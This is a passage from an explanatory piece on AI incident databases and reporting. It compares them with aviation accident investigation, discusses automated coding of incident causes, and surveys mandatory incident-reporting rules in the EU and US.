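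Automated coding has the same limit, because a model cannot recover a cause that no reporter wrote down. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight language models with two expert reviewers. Even a model that matched the experts perfectly would have this limit, though it would save much work. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a newer collection for AI agents, requires an entry for how each failure happened and marks the field as missing when the sources do not support an answer. This will leave many gaps, but they are more useful to researchers than guesses that could be mistaken for findings.

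### What aviation investigators have

Accidents are easier to define in aviation than in AI. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Business Rules* define an aircraft accident as an event between the time anyone boards an aircraft to fly and the time everyone has left it, in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is seriously damaged. McGregor gives the example of a small cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew put it out quickly and an accident if it burns them. AI can be part of almost any activity, so editors who classify AI incidents need many more rules and have to use more judgement.

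The larger difference is that the AI Incident Database is limited mainly to what journalists, courts and companies have made public. The NTSB's aviation database combines flight logs with the findings of expert investigators, including the weather, the phase of flight and the human factors. The investigators also publish their conclusions, so other airlines and manufacturers can learn from them.

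Governments are beginning to require reports of AI incidents, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, once its rules for those systems apply. In the United States, the duties depend on the product. Makers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, and companies must report certain crashes of automated cars to the federal road safety agency. A company whose gun detector wrongly sends police to a school appears to have no comparable federal duty.

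Mandatory reporting does not by itself reveal what caused an incident. For example, the reports to the FDA about the TruDi surgical system do not show whether its AI was at fault. Investigators would also need the logs, access to the version of the software in use at the time, and permission to publish their findings.

They could not examine every case this closely. A workable system might investigate all deaths and a random sample of lesser incidents and near misses. The random sample would show how common each cause is among reported cases.
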